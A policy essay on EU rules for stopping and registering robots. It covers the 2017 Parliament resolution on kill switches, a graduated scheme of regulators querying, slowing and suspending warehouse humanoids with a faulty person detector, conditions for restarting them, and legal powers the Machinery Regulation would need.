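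The European Parliament considered registration and stop mechanisms long before humanoids were on sale. On 16 February 2017 it adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots by 396 votes to 123, based on a report by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation and included a draft code of conduct with model "licences" for designers and users.

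Under the model licence, designers were to build in obvious kill switches consistent with reasonable design, and users could not modify a robot to work as a weapon. The Parliament also wanted an EU register for advanced robots, where necessary for specific categories, and suggested that a new agency might manage it. These ideas received less attention than its suggestion that the most sophisticated robots might one day have legal status as "electronic persons", which many robotics and legal experts opposed.

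The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed the licences or a general register of robots. Parts of the ideas survive in other laws:

| Proposal in 2017 | What exists or is planned |
|---|---|
| Kill switches | Machinery needs an emergency stop in most cases; rules on human oversight of high-risk AI in machines are due by August 2028 |
| Register of advanced robots | The AI Act's database mainly covers high-risk AI in areas such as recruitment, not robots in general |
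| Limits on users' modifications | No licence for users, but the Machinery Regulation requires robots to prevent hazardous changes to safety functions |

The register is a greater loss than the emergency stop, which mainly helps people near the robot, or the ban on weapons, which would not have stopped the warehouse owner from changing the slowing distance. An authority that wants to stop every robot with a faulty person detector has to know where those robots are. It can ask the manufacturer for sales figures and distributor details, but owners may since have resold their robots. A register would also list people who own robots at home, so it should probably cover commercial fleets first. For home robots, the manufacturer could send a stop order to every machine with the faulty software without giving the authority the owners' names.

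### A graduated response for the warehouse robot

Suppose a worker reports that a humanoid robot passed her at full speed while she was crouching. The authority could respond in four steps, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. The time limits are suggestions.

| Step | Evidence needed | Time limit | Does EU product law clearly allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A credible report or an unfamiliar software fingerprint | Answer within 4 hours | Yes, to the manufacturer; not clearly to the owner |
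| Reduced mode | No satisfactory answer, or one failed test | 7 days | Only as a correction by the manufacturer |
| Suspension of one robot | Two independent failed checks, or a serious injury | 72 hours, unless confirmed | No, but a labour inspector can often order it |
| Suspension of all robots with that software | Failures at unrelated sites, or proof of a common fault | 10 working days, then outside review | Not expressly as a temporary measure |

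At nine in the morning the authority asks the owner and manufacturer for the robot's tracing log and a signed report of its software. The owner says nothing has changed. By one o'clock the manufacturer has not answered, so the authority orders reduced mode, and the safety controller caps the robot's speed at 0.3 metres per second everywhere.

An inspector arrives at three, clears the aisle of people and briefly lifts the cap for a test. The robot doesn't slow down for a crouching dummy. This result and an independent ceiling sensor's record of the morning's pass are enough to suspend the robot for 72 hours. The robot puts down its box, kneels and switches off its motors.

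The inspector then has to find out whether other robots are dangerous. If the slowing distance in the settings file is half a metre instead of two, the cause is probably local. The authority should check the owner's other 299 humanoids, but has little reason to stop robots elsewhere. If every file matches its reference value, the approved software may be at fault, for example because a new detector for people misses crouching workers.

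To check this, the inspector asks colleagues to test one robot at each of two warehouses with different owners. If a healthy robot fails the test 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, two healthy robots would both fail once in 10,000 cases. If both robots fail, the authority suspends every robot whose detector has the same fingerprint. Robots with the previous detector can keep working. Suspending the robot model instead would stop them too, and could miss another model that uses the faulty detector.

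The manufacturer slows all the affected robots at once and then stops them in groups. If a robot's sudden absence could endanger someone, as in a hospital, the authority could let it run in reduced mode until staff have arranged a replacement.

Every suspension order should lapse unless the authority confirms it with evidence. When an order lapses, the robot should run in reduced mode until someone has checked it, so that it does not return to full speed just because an official forgot to renew the order. Based on the figures used earlier, stopping 300 humanoids by mistake costs €60,000 a day. The state should pay at least part of that cost if a tribunal finds that the authority had no reasonable grounds. It should not pay for every order that later proves unnecessary, because officials would then hesitate even when the evidence was good.

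### Conditions for restarting

Waymo's experience shows why a company's description of a repair isn't enough to prove that it works. The company paused its freeway service after the incidents in May, and Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. Waymo gradually brought the service back from late July, but by November its cars were entering construction zones again.

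For the warehouse humanoid, the authority could set four conditions:

1. The programs, settings, prompt and memory match an approved version.
2. Investigators know how the change happened, and the manufacturer or owner has closed that route.
3. The robot passes 299 trials without a violation, many of them with crouching dummies.
4. Someone who neither made the change nor profits from it approves the restart.

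The second condition could keep a robot switched off indefinitely if investigators never found the cause. In that case the manufacturer could replace the robot's computer and all its passwords and keys, then ask for a restart on that basis.

A fleet should restart in stages, because trials cannot include everything that happens in a real warehouse. If 30 of the 300 humanoids work for one day, they pass people about 6,000 times. An independent monitor can slow any robot that approaches someone too fast and count its interventions. If there are none, the inspector can be 95% confident that the robots would break the rule in fewer than about 0.05% of passes under similar conditions. The next group could then start.

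### Powers that the law would need to add

The most important power that authorities lack is the power to order a robot's user to stop it. An owner who has altered a humanoid may be the only person who can switch it off, especially if it has been disconnected from the manufacturer's network. The Machinery Regulation could be amended to let an authority order any professional user to stop a particular robot for a limited time, whether or not the manufacturer was at fault.

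The authority also needs an express power to order the manufacturer to stop robots temporarily or switch them to a reduced mode, instead of relying on the phrase about rendering products inoperable. If the faulty software is used in several countries, the Commission should be able to apply the order across the EU within a day. It already has an urgent procedure for robots that comply with the rules but still present a risk, and legislators could extend that procedure to robots that break the rules.

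Official powers should be more limited in private homes. An authority should be able to have the manufacturer slow or stop a home robot when its software is dangerous, but should need consent or a court order to enter the home and inspect the robot. If the owner has disconnected the robot and refuses entry, the authority may be unable to stop it before a court decides. That risk is worth accepting in most cases, but not when a child or visitor is in immediate danger.
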